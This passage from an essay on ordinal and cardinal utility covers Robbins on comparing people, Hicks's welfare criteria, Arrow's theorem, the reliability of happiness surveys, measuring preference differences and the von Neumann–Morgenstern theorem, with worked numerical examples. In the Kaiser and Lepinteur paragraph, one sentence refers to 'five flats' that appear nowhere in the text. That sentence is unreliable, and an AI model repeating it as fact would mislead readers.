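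| Average score with drug A | 2.5 | 7.75 |
| Average score with drug B | 2 | 9 |
| Drug with the higher average | A | B |

Her ranking doesn't determine how much better slight pain is than severe pain, or whether she should gamble on drug A for her next attack. The same problem arises without risk if she expects exactly four attacks this year. Changing from A to B then makes one attack much better and three slightly worse, and whether the gain outweighs the losses depends on the scores. To decide without scores, she would have to rank whole years rather than single attacks. Engineers face a similar problem when they collect human rankings of an AI system's answers.

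If her ranking also covers money, it can show that she would pay up to £80 to turn a severe attack into a slight one, and up to £10 to turn a slight one into none. These amounts are large-scale versions of marginal rates of substitution, so they are ordinal facts. They give the relative sizes of the two improvements only if each pound is worth the same to her, and we can't establish that from her ranking.

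Concavity requires more than an order but less than a full cardinal scale. For income, it means that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. In *Cardinality versus Ordinality* (2006), the economist Michael Mandler classifies assumptions by the set of utility functions that each one allows. He places concavity between the ordinal and cardinal assumptions because concave functions stay concave under some increasing transformations that are not affine, but not under all of them.

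For example, if utility is the square root of income, a rise from £10,000 to £20,000 adds 1.3 times as much utility as a rise from £20,000 to £30,000. If utility is the logarithm of income, the first rise adds 1.7 times as much. Both functions are concave, so concavity determines which rise adds more utility but not how much more. Squaring the incomes ranks them in the same order but makes the second rise add more, so concavity rules it out.

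Mandler applied this to the convex indifference curves that Hicks assumed without much justification. A concave utility function always produces convex curves, so an economist can use concavity to explain them without claiming to know exact ratios of utility differences. Mandler also found that a rival explanation by Kenneth Arrow and Tjalling Koopmans, which economists had taken to be ordinal, depends on cardinal utility.

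### Robbins and comparisons between people

If the four migraines belong to four different patients, we also have to compare one person's scale with another's, and each scale has its own arbitrary unit.

Economists had long compared different people's satisfaction when arguing for redistribution. They reasoned that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so transferring a pound from the rich person to the poor one increases total satisfaction. If both people have the same concave utility function, this argument doesn't depend on its exact shape. Suppose they earn £10,000 and £30,000, and a transfer gives each of them £20,000. Measured in thousands of pounds, the sum of the square roots rises from 8.6 to 8.9, and the sum of the logarithms rises from 5.7 to 6.0. But the argument requires both people to have the same function, measured in the same units.

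The British economist Lionel Robbins objected to that requirement in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He accepted that we can observe how one person ranks things and ask another person for their ranking, which is all the theory of exchange needs. But neither observation nor introspection can test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Robbins concluded that assuming people have equal capacities for satisfaction may be a good basis for policy, but that this is an ethical premise, which economics can't establish.

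Robbins explained how he had come to this view in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod. He recalled a story about a Brahmin who told a British official that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with the Brahmin, but he could not see how to prove him wrong scientifically. He thought his disagreement with Harrod made little practical difference, since he too was willing to count people equally when judging policies. Even Mises Wire, a website that publishes arguments against comparing utility between people, acknowledges that Robbins did not call such comparisons meaningless.

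Robbins's argument is strongest against precise claims, such as that a pound brings a poor man 1.7 times as much satisfaction as it brings a rich man. It is less convincing against rough ones. Few people doubt that a broken leg usually hurts one person more than a mosquito bite hurts another. If Robbins's standard rules out that judgement because we can't directly observe other people's pain, it also threatens the judgement that other people feel pain at all.

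### Improvements that harm nobody

Hicks accepted Robbins's objection, but he didn't want economists to stop advising on policy. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), he compared measuring social welfare to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist who adds up the readings has to give each one a weight, and equal weights are just one possible choice.

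His solution relies on a criterion from Pareto. A change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement whatever weights we use, and we can identify it from each person's ranking alone. Suppose Ann would give up a loaf for half a pound of cheese, and Ben would give two pounds of cheese for a loaf. If Ann gives Ben a loaf for one pound of cheese, both gain. Hicks called an arrangement optimal when no such improvement remains. In an optimum, everyone who consumes both bread and cheese must have the same marginal rate of substitution between them.

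This criterion leaves most questions about distribution open. Hicks pointed out that there are indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth. An arrangement in which Ann owns nearly everything may be one of them, because any transfer to Ben would harm her. Most real policies also harm somebody. Nicholas Kaldor, whose work Hicks was building on, proposed approving a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Nobody loses if the compensation is paid, but the test doesn't require payment. A policy that gives a rich man £11 and costs a poor man £10 therefore passes, which means the test still weights people by money. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the test.

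Scarantino's *Values in Economic Science* describes removing comparisons between people as a central innovation of this "new welfare economics". Without these comparisons, economists' recommendations were less controversial, but there were far fewer they could make.

### Majority votes and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is another way to combine rankings, but it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If two of three people prefer a park to a library, the park wins, even if those two are nearly indifferent and the third desperately needs the library.

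With three options, majority voting may not even produce a ranking. Suppose a town has money for one project.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Park |
| Cara | Pool | Park | Library |

Ann and Cara prefer the park to the library. Ann and Ben prefer the library to the pool. Ben and Cara prefer the pool to the park. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each voter's ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century.

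In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. He considered rules that turn the rankings of a finite group of people into one complete and transitive ranking of at least three options. In the now standard version of the theorem, no rule can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
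- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking places x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

(In 1951 Arrow used two other conditions in place of the second. Together with the third, they imply it.)

The third condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, prevents a rule from using the other entries in a ranking as a clue to how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. A points system uses the other entries this way. Suppose first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. Three voters rank the park first, the library second and the pool last, while two rank the library first, the pool second and the park last. The library wins with 7 points to the park's 6. If those two voters swap the pool and the park, the park wins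 with 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about the park and the library.

One way out is to weaken the first condition. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle if the options lie on a line, such as from low to high spending, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Another way is to give the rule more information than rankings. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* gives a related result for rules that use utility functions. If such a rule satisfies the first and third conditions, and treats two options as equal whenever everyone is indifferent between them, then it ranks options using only each person's utilities from them. One rule of this kind adds up everyone's utilities, and it does not let any one person dictate the result.

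The extra information has to include comparisons between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains if each person has a cardinal utility function but the scales are not comparable. On the other hand, if we can compare only levels of welfare, we can rank options by how well off the worst-off person is, without knowing any differences. So cardinal utility and comparisons between people are separate additions to a ranking. (A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 derives a sum of utilities from choices under risk.)

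### Material need and satisfaction

Robbins assumed that the economists he criticised were comparing satisfactions. *Were the Ordinalists Wrong About Welfare Economics?* (Robert Cooter and Peter Rappoport, 1984) disputes this. In their view, earlier welfare economists used "utility" to mean something closer to the fulfilment of material needs such as food, shelter and health. An investigator can observe that one family is malnourished and another is not, without measuring what either feels. Cooter and Rappoport therefore argue that the ordinalists changed the questions economists asked rather than making scientific progress on the old ones. As Davis summarises their argument, ordinalism also did not end normative economics, because it brought its own research agenda built around Pareto's criterion.

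The writings of A. C. Pigou, the leading welfare economist of the period, only partly support this history. He favoured guaranteeing everyone a minimum of housing, food and other material conditions. But in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he complained that some economists used "utility" both for satisfaction and for how strongly people desire a thing, and he chose to use it for satisfaction. He thought the distinction mattered because people sometimes desire things that turn out to give them little satisfaction. He also defended comparisons between groups by analogy, arguing that groups that are similar on average in ways we can test probably have similar capacities for satisfaction too.

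Cooter and Rappoport's point about method holds even if they overstate how widely economists shared it. Economists can compare different people's need for food, but they may not be able to compare their pleasure. An economist who measures need still has to decide how much food is worth a given amount of shelter, and why need should matter more than what people prefer.

### Ranked answers in happiness surveys

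A more direct way to compare satisfaction is to ask people about it. Economists largely gave up measuring feelings after Robbins, but the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* dates the return of interest to the 1970s. The US General Social Survey, for instance, asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Researchers then compare the average happiness of different groups.

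*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that answers to happiness surveys can't establish which group is happier on average without further assumptions. One difficulty is that each answer covers a range of feelings, and Bond told Purdue University (2019) that the surveys can't measure differences in intensity within a category. Even if group A's answers look happier than group B's, a few people in A who say "not too happy" could be miserable enough to pull A's average below B's.

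For a question with three possible answers, Bond and Lang's empirical appendix (2018) gives the condition under which group A must have a higher average than group B: nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. None of the data Bond and Lang examined met this condition.

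Researchers usually get around the difficulty by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, within each group. Bond and Lang showed that this settles the order of the averages only if the groups' distributions have exactly the same spread. Otherwise, an increasing transformation can reverse the order. Suppose happiness in group A has mean 1 and variance 1, and in group B it has mean 0.8 and variance 1.4. If we replace each person's happiness h with exp(ch), where c is positive, a group with mean μ and variance σ² has a new mean of

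exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

With c = 2, the average is exp(4), or about 55, for group A and exp(4.4), or about 81, for group B. Group B now has the higher average because the transformation stretches the top of the scale, where B has more people.

Bond and Lang applied such transformations to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and reversed all of them. One was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country but that countries don't always become happier as they grow richer. In the American data, average happiness on a normal scale was slightly lower in years with higher national income, but happiness also varied less between people. A transformation that stretches the bottom of the scale gives more weight to deep unhappiness, and on the stretched scale average happiness rises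 with income.

*Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) notes that these reversals assume everyone converts feelings into answers in the same way. If men say "very happy" more readily than women do, there is a further problem, a version of Hicks's mismatched thermometers. Bond and Lang tested for a common conversion in surveys with four or more answer options, assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution or a transformation of one, and rejected it every time.

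Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, replied that researchers should compare medians. The median person stays in the middle under any increasing transformation, so the order of two medians can't reverse. In a normal distribution the median equals the mean, and Chen and colleagues conclude that all nine findings hold for medians. They also developed a method that doesn't assume a normal distribution and used it to find support for the Easterlin paradox in the United States. However, a median measures something different from an average. If 51 people in 100 become slightly happier and the other 49 become miserable, the median can rise.

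Other replies add information. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) uses the time people take to answer. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two categories, so response times provide evidence about the distribution within each category.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) studied how uneven the steps between answers are. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to place the answers of a 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale along a line, so that the distances matched how they had understood the scale. They then scored the unevenness of the gaps from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, for a scale with a single jump. Squaring the scores of the five flats gives about 0.22 on this measure. The average respondent scored 0.17 in the paper's preferred analysis.

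Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results can change sign if any increasing transformation is allowed, and about 25% can if the unevenness has to stay within a plausible range. They also found that asking people to rate their life satisfaction on a continuous scale gave nearly the same results as asking them to choose a category, which suggests that differences within categories matter less in practice than Bond and Lang's theorem allows.

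Estimates of relative size are much less reliable than estimates of sign. To set fair compensation, a government would need to know how much income makes up for being unemployed, and that amount varies substantially even under plausible spacings of the answers. The fall from 60% to 25% also depends on evidence about how far apart people place the answers, which a ranking doesn't contain.

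## Can strength of preference be measured without gambles?

There are two ways to measure strength of preference without gambles. The first is to ask a person to compare changes as well as options, such as whether moving from a bedsit to a studio is a bigger improvement than moving from a flat to a house. The second applies to options with separate features, such as a flat's size and its distance from work, and uses the rate at which the person trades one feature for the other. Both assume more about the person than a complete and transitive ranking.

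### The debate over ranking changes

The idea of comparing changes goes back to a passage in Pareto's *Manual*. Pareto accepted that a consumer choosing among four bundles of goods, w, x, y and z, might know whether he would gain more by moving from x to w or from z to y. According to Baccelli and Mongin, Pareto thought such comparisons were too imprecise for science and left them out of his theory.

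In 1934 the Polish economist Oskar Lange took up the passage and based a theory on two postulates, that a person can rank bundles and that she can also rank the changes from one bundle to another. Lange claimed that together they make utility cardinal. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had already compared changes formally in 1926, and Caldini (2023), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, uses a definition equivalent to Frisch's.

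Allen replied in 1935 that the postulate about changes was "something quite new". He argued that nobody can express it in terms of acts of choice, so the only evidence for it would come from introspection or asking other people about their experiences. This objection matters only to economists who refuse to rely on what people say about themselves. Hicks and Allen had shown that demand theory could do without such evidence, but not that the evidence was worthless.

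Lange's proof was also unsound, as the mathematician Franz Alt and others soon showed. Lange's postulates are too weak in two ways. First, a ranking of changes may satisfy them without fitting any set of numbers. Suppose a first promotion at a bank would be a bigger improvement for someone than a first promotion at a school, and a second promotion at the bank a bigger improvement than a second at the school. If her preferences correspond to differences between numbers, two promotions at the bank must be a bigger improvement than two at the school, because differences add up. Measurement theorists call this condition concatenation, and it doesn't follow from Lange's postulates. A ranking of changes may also fit many sets of numbers when there are only a few options.

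In 1936 Alt gave axioms for a ranking of changes and derived a utility function from them. Baccelli and Mongin count his result among the first representation theorems, which derive numbers from conditions on preferences. Economists were slow to notice Alt's work.

In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson adopted Lange's idea of cardinal utility in a paper that infers utility from how people spread their income over time. In 1938 he realized how much the measurement of differences depends on concatenation, and he wrote that there was "absolutely no a priori reason" why anyone's preferences should obey it. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson already had doubts in 1937, because cardinal utility required mental abilities that he found implausible. She adds that he doesn't seem to have really read Alt's paper, although Lange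 had drawn his attention to it and its approach was similar to his own.

Moscati concludes that cardinal utility in today's sense arose during the ordinal revolution, out of this debate about ranking changes. Many popular histories assume it came earlier. The debate was most intense from 1934 to 1938 and ended by 1944. In Moscati's account, Samuelson played a pivotal role in defining and popularising the idea, despite his own doubts.

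### How ordered differences narrow the numbers

In modern terms, a utility function u represents strength of preference if

(w over x) is at least as strong as (y over z) if and only if u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z)

*The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) gives conditions under which such a function exists and is cardinal when the options vary continuously, as amounts of money do. The ranking of changes must be complete, transitive and continuous, and it must satisfy concatenation. Reversing two changes must also reverse their order, so if moving from x to w is a bigger gain than moving from z to y, moving back from w to x must be a bigger loss than moving back from y to z.

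With only a few options, a ranking of the changes between them narrows the range of possible scores but doesn't determine exact ones. Suppose a woman ranks four flats from A (worst) to D (best). We can choose the zero and the unit by scoring A at 0 and D at 100. If we know only how she ranks the flats, B and C can have any scores in between, as long as C's is higher.

There are six moves to a better flat, and so 15 pairs of moves to compare. In nine of these pairs, we already know which move is the bigger improvement, because one move contains the other. For example, the move from A to D contains the move from B to C, so it must be the bigger improvement. In the other six pairs, neither move contains the other.

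Suppose she tells us that the move from A to B is a bigger improvement than the move from B to D, and that the move from C to D is bigger than the move from B to C. These two answers are enough to order all six remaining pairs. For instance, the move from A to B must be bigger than the move from C to D, because the move from C to D is only part of the move from B to D. The table shows how her answers narrow the possible scores. Its last column gives the share of possible scores that remain, measured as an area on a graph of B's score against C's.

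| What we know | Score of B | Score of C | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the flats | 0 to 100 | Between B's score and 100 | All |
| Also, A to B is bigger than B to D | 50 to 100 | Between B's score and 100 | A quarter |
| Also, C to D is bigger than B to C | 50 to 100 | Closer to B's score than to 100 | An eighth |
| Both comparisons are ties instead | 50 | 75 | A single point |

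After her two answers, she has ranked every flat and every change, so Lange's postulates hold. But her utility is not cardinal, because her answers fit both the scores 0, 60, 75 and 100 and the scores 0, 90, 94 and 100. The move from A to B is 2.4 times as large as the move from C to D on the first set and 15 times as large on the second.

Exact ties remove the slack, and with enough options we can find as many ties as we need. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, assume that there is an option halfway between any two others. They thought this was realistic because people in psychology experiments had picked out a tone midway between two others. If the woman can find a flat halfway between A and D, it scores 50. She can then halve the intervals on either side, and after seven rounds of halving she can place any flat to within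 one point.

Even this scale is cardinal only if we agree to measure strength of preference by subtracting scores. Suppose three flats score 1, 2 and 3, so the two steps between them are equal. We could instead score them 2, 4 and 8 and measure strength of preference by dividing scores. The two steps would still be equal, because each flat scores twice as much as the one below. The new scores are not a positive affine transformation of the old ones, yet they fit the same comparisons. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function relatively cardinal if it is fixed up to a positive affine transformation only once such a formula has been chosen. They doubt that decision theory will ever produce anything stronger.

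### Differences that a ranking already contains

Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, shows that a ranking alone can settle some comparisons of strength of preference, although economists often say that differences in utility have no meaning if utility is ordinal. From a ranking, we know that a change for the better beats a change for the worse, and that an improvement is larger than any other improvement it contains. Someone can rank four distinct options a, b, c and d in 24 possible orders. In two-thirds of them, the ranking alone is enough to tell whether she prefers a to b more strongly than c to d.

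Baccelli also proves that comparisons made this way satisfy concatenation and the other standard conditions for measuring differences, except completeness. He concludes that these conditions are not arbitrary from an ordinal point of view, contrary to what Samuelson wrote about concatenation, and that an ordinalist would have to add only completeness.

This answers Samuelson only in part. Concatenation holds for the nine pairs of moves that we can order from the woman's ranking of flats, but she could still violate it when she judges the other six. She might find the move from A to B bigger than the one from B to C, and the one from B to C bigger than the one from C to D, yet find the move from B to D bigger than the one from A to C. Her ranking of moves would be complete and transitive, but no scores could fit it. Whether people judge changes consistently is an empirical question.

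The point about contained improvements also bears on Arrow's theorem. If a voter ranks four projects, we know she prefers her first choice to her last more strongly than she prefers her second to her third, but Arrow's independence condition requires a voting rule to ignore this information. Baccelli credits the economist David Mayston with making this criticism in 1974.

### Reading differences from payments, work and exchanges

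Allen had assumed that choices can't show how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, writing with Muriel Winet, proposed three kinds of choice that might show this. They saw "little reason to be ashamed" of relying on introspection in fields such as welfare economics, but Suppes thought choices were better evidence.

Suppes and Winet's first proposal uses willingness to pay. Suppose Jones owns a toaster and a floor waxer, and would rather have a mixer than the toaster and a blender than the waxer. If he would pay up to $20 to replace the toaster with the mixer, but only $12 to replace the waxer with the blender, then the difference in utility between the mixer and the toaster is larger than that between the blender and the waxer. Suppes and Winet need to assume only that he would pay more for a larger difference, not that $20 is worth five-thirds as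 much to him as $12.

However, Jones's preferences now have to cover combinations of appliances and money. They have to be separable, meaning that he ranks amounts of money the same way whichever appliances he owns. They also have to be continuous, so that some amount of money exactly makes up for the difference between two appliances. Baccelli and Mongin regard both separability and continuity as substantial assumptions. An appliance would also distort the results if it changed how much money mattered to him. For example, someone who swaps a bicycle for a car now needs money for petrol.

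Willingness to work is similar. Jones might do five hours of work for the mixer and three for the blender. This assumes that his dislike of an extra hour of work doesn't depend on what he owns. If the work is polishing floors, his answers may depend on whether he would still have the waxer.

The third proposal doesn't need money or work. An experimenter takes six household appliances of about the same price and finds a housewife who owns none of them. The experimenter gives her two at random, say the toaster and the waxer, and lets her trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Suppes and Winet expect her to choose the trade that adds more utility. By repeating this with other appliances, the experimenter can compare every difference in utility with every other.

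Their colleague Donald Davidson pointed out that we can also describe her as choosing between pairs. If she trades the toaster, she ends up with the waffle iron and the waxer, and if she trades the waxer, she ends up with the toaster and the blender. She prefers the first pair if

u(waffle iron) + u(waxer) > u(toaster) + u(blender)

Rearranging this gives a comparison of differences:

u(waffle iron) − u(toaster) > u(blender) − u(waxer)

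The method therefore works only if the utilities of the two appliances can be added together, which means that neither appliance affects the value of the other. This condition fails if she uses the mixer to make batter for the waffle iron, because she then loses more by giving up the mixer when she has the waffle iron. Suppes and Winet saw this as an advantage, since the experiment would test whether utilities are independent instead of assuming that they are.

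Suppes and Winet's theorem ignores the direction of a change, so a move from the toaster to the waffle iron counts the same as a move back. Baccelli and Mongin note that it would be absurd to be indifferent between the two moves. Suppes and his co-authors published axioms that account for direction in 1971. There was also little evidence that the proposals worked. In 1965 Suppes and the psychologist Duncan Luce wrote that they knew of no experiments that had tried to measure differences in utility with payments or work.

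### Which part of ordinalism each author rejects

Baccelli and Mongin use their three tenets of ordinalism to separate these positions.

| | Utility merely represents preferences | Preferences only rank options | Choices reveal only the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Lange and Alt | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Suppes | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

If preferences only rank options, choices can reveal nothing beyond that ranking, but someone who believes that preferences also have strength can consistently accept or deny that choices reveal it. Lange and his followers relied on introspection, although Alt briefly considered looking for evidence in choices. None of them went back to treating utility as a feeling of satisfaction.

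Suppes also hoped to measure strength of preference from choices between gambles, and from how often a person picks one option over another. Baccelli and Mongin reject both methods and defend only choices like the housewife's. She may not want to make either trade, however, so the experimenter would have to force her to choose the one she dislikes less. Baccelli and Mongin reply that experiments on gambling are just as artificial. The experimenter could also avoid forced trades by asking about the reverse trades, which would be improvements, and inferring how she ranks the original trades from the rule that reversing two changes reverses their order.

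Davidson's redescription gives an ordinalist a better reply. If the housewife is choosing between pairs of appliances, her choices reveal a ranking of pairs, which is consistent with all three tenets. We can draw conclusions about how strongly she prefers a waffle iron to a toaster only if we also assume that the utilities of the two appliances in a pair are independent. So the experiment shows that choices can determine a scale of differences, but an ordinalist can still deny that the scale measures strength of preference.

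### Trade-offs between independent parts

Adding utilities also works when the parts of an option are of different kinds. Suppose a flat hunter cares only about a flat's size and her commute. Her preferences are additive if we can score each size and each commute separately and rank the flats by the total:

U(size, commute) = v(size) + w(commute)

We can find the scores from her ranking of whole flats. Suppose she is indifferent between a flat of 30 square metres with a 30-minute commute and one of 36 square metres with a 40-minute commute. The extra 6 square metres then make up for commuting 40 minutes instead of 30. Suppose she would need 44 square metres instead of 36 to accept the same change in commute, and 55 instead of 44. All three increases in size make up for the same loss, so they have the same value. If 30 square metres scores 0 and each increase adds 1, then 36, 44 and 55 square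 metres score 1, 2 and 3.

We can score commutes in the same way, using the difference between 30 and 36 square metres as the unit. We already know that this difference makes up for commuting 40 minutes instead of 30. Suppose it also makes up for commuting 48 minutes instead of 40. If a 30-minute commute scores 0, then a 40-minute commute scores −1 and a 48-minute commute scores −2.

| Size | Score | Commute | Score |
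|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m² | 0 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| 36 m² | 1 | 40 minutes | −1 |
| 44 m² | 2 | 48 minutes | −2 |
| 55 m² | 3 | | |

The improvement from 30 to 44 square metres is now twice as large as the improvement from 44 to 55. We never asked her how strong her preferences were, and nothing depended on chance. We can also predict, for example, that she should be indifferent between a 55-square-metre flat with a 48-minute commute and a 36-square-metre flat with a 30-minute commute, since both score 1.

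These scores are consistent only if her preferences meet certain conditions. One is that her ranking of flats that share a feature doesn't depend on what that feature is. With two parts this is a weak condition, since it's enough that she always prefers more space and a shorter commute. We also need the Thomsen condition, which concerns sets of three indifferences. She has told us that she is indifferent

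- between 36 m² with 30 minutes and 44 m² with 40 minutes, and
- between 30 m² with 40 minutes and 36 m² with 48 minutes.

Under the Thomsen condition, she must then be indifferent between 30 m² with 30 minutes and 44 m² with 48 minutes. The scores also imply this, because both flats total 0. If she prefers one of them, no additive scores fit her preferences, even if she always likes more space and a shorter commute.

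When three or more parts matter to her, the Thomsen condition is unnecessary. If flats also differ in rent, for example, her ranking of flats with the same rent must not depend on that rent, so she has to trade size against commuting time in the same way at every rent. This is a much stronger condition than preferring more space at every commute. Wakker's theorems cover both cases, assuming that her ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. The result for three or more parts extends one from Debreu's 1960 paper. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* uses the same geometry for independent parts and for two kinds of choice under chance. For the flats, the method is to stretch the axes of a graph of size against commute until the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. The stretched axes then give the scores.

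Allen found in 1934 that the scores for each good are fixed except for the choice of unit and zero, but only if we write utility as a sum of those scores. For example, a shopper might rank bundles of x loaves of bread and y units of cheese by xy. If the amount of cheese stays the same, going from 10 to 20 loaves is worth as much as going from 20 to 40 on the additive scale log x + log y, but only half as much on the scale xy.

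Adams and Fagot (1956), in *A Model of Riskless Choice*, describe an experiment on additive preferences. People imagined they were employers choosing between candidates for an executive job who differed in intelligence and in ability to handle people. With four levels of each, there are 16 candidates and 120 pairs. In 84 of those pairs, one candidate is at least as good in both respects and better in one, so the choice is easy to predict. The other 36 require a trade-off. A theory that assumes only a transitive ranking can predict some of these choices from others, but the additive theory can predict more, and these extra predictions make it possible to test the additive theory.

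With so few levels, an employer's choices may not fix the scores. Adams and Fagot point out that in some cases we can learn only the order of the differences, as with the four flats, and that an interval scale needs more restrictive conditions. They also warn that if we use the additive theory to find the scores, a successful prediction shows only that some additive scores fit the choices, not that those scores match a scale we would get in another way.

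In their view, whether different methods agree is an empirical question. Judging by the flat hunter's trade-offs, going from 30 to 44 square metres is worth two-thirds as much to her as going from 30 to 55. We might get a different fraction if we asked her to compare improvements directly or watched her choose between gambles.

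## Does choice under risk make utility cardinal?

Choice under risk makes utility cardinal only in a limited sense. The choices are between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a treatment that works three times in four. If a person's choices satisfy four axioms, we can represent them by the expected value of a utility function that is fixed up to a positive affine transformation. Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether the function also measures how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another.

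### The axioms and the theorem

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed judging a gamble by its expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived this approach in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). According to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, their work was influential mainly for its attempt to base the approach on axioms about preferences between lotteries.

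Let L ≽ M mean that a person ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M, L ≻ M that she strictly prefers L, and L ~ M that she is indifferent. Let pL + (1 − p)N be the lottery that gives her L with probability p and N otherwise. Several equivalent lists of axioms exist, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use essentially these four:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
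|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | Her comparisons form a ranking | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | No lottery is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always outweighs everything else | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N for some p and q between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which is better | L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any p above 0 and below 1 |

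The first two axioms are the familiar conditions for a preference ordering, applied to lotteries. Someone who would refuse an extra pound if it came with any chance of death, however small, violates continuity. Her preferences resemble those of the shopper who always puts bread before cheese.

To see the appeal of independence, suppose a coin toss decides whether a person gets N or her pick of L and M, and she has to pick before the toss. If the coin lands tails, she gets N whatever she picked. Her pick matters only if it lands heads, so she should pick whichever of L and M she prefers. The theory also assumes that she cares only about the overall probability of each outcome, not how many coin tosses or draws produce it.

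The theorem has two parts. According to the existence part, anyone who satisfies the axioms has a utility function u on outcomes such that

L ≽ M if and only if the expected value of u under L is at least its expected value under M

The uniqueness part of the theorem is that another function v represents her choices in the same way if and only if v = au + b, with a > 0. Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* also proves the converse, that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) formalised the result in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* so that a computer can check it. The long argument about the theorem concerns its interpretation, and nobody seriously disputes the mathematics.

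### Finding the numbers

Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. We can choose the zero and the unit by setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. We then offer her B for sure or a lottery between A and C, and adjust the chance of A until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of A is 80%, then

u(B) = 0.8 × u(A) + 0.2 × u(C) = 0.8

For the woman with migraines, let A be no pain, B slight pain and C severe pain. Her ranking of the three didn't determine whether she should take the drug that makes every attack slight or the one that stops three attacks in four and leaves the fourth severe. But the first drug has a utility of 0.8 and the second has an expected utility of 0.75, so she should take the first. On this scale, the step from severe to slight pain is four times as large as the step from slight pain to none.

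We defined each outcome's utility by comparing the outcome with a lottery, but the same numbers also work for lotteries we never asked about. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why by substitution. Suppose the woman is also indifferent between moderate pain and a 50% chance of A (otherwise C), so that moderate pain has a utility of 0.5. Now suppose she faces a lottery with an even chance of slight or moderate pain. By independence, we can replace slight pain with its equivalent, an 80% chance of A, and moderate pain with a 50% chance of A. The total chance of A is then half of 80% plus half of 50%, or 65%. So the lottery has a utility of 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5.

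The scale also extends past its endpoints. Suppose she is indifferent between a severe attack and a lottery with a 90% chance of no pain and a 10% chance of an attack lasting a week. Since 0 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × u(week), the week-long attack has a utility of −9. If we instead set the week-long attack at 0 and no pain at 1, severe pain has a utility of 0.9 and slight pain 0.98. The step from severe to slight is still four times the step from slight to none, because the new scale is a positive affine transformation of the old one.

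All this assumes she treats a stated chance of 80% as 80%. If she acts as though it were 70%, we will give slight pain the wrong utility. Baccelli and Mongin report that Suppes found the assumption very dubious. With Davidson, he turned to a method that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched in 1926. The experimenter looks for an event where the person is equally happy to win the larger prize if it happens or if it doesn't. That event counts as an even chance for her, whatever its objective probability.

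Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried this in experiments they published in 1957. Finding a suitable event was harder than they expected, because their subjects seemed to prefer heads to tails and odd numbers to even ones. They finally used a die with a nonsense syllable, either ZEJ or ZOJ, on each face, and offered bets with gains and losses of a few cents. They derived utility functions where they could, but Suppes later recognised that the data did not settle whether people maximise expected utility.

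### Cardinal within a formula

The theorem puzzled economists who had learned from Hicks and Allen to do without measurable utility. Some claimed von Neumann and Morgenstern had revived the old quantity of satisfaction. Others claimed the two had found a new kind of cardinal utility, and a third group claimed the utility in the theorem was really ordinal.

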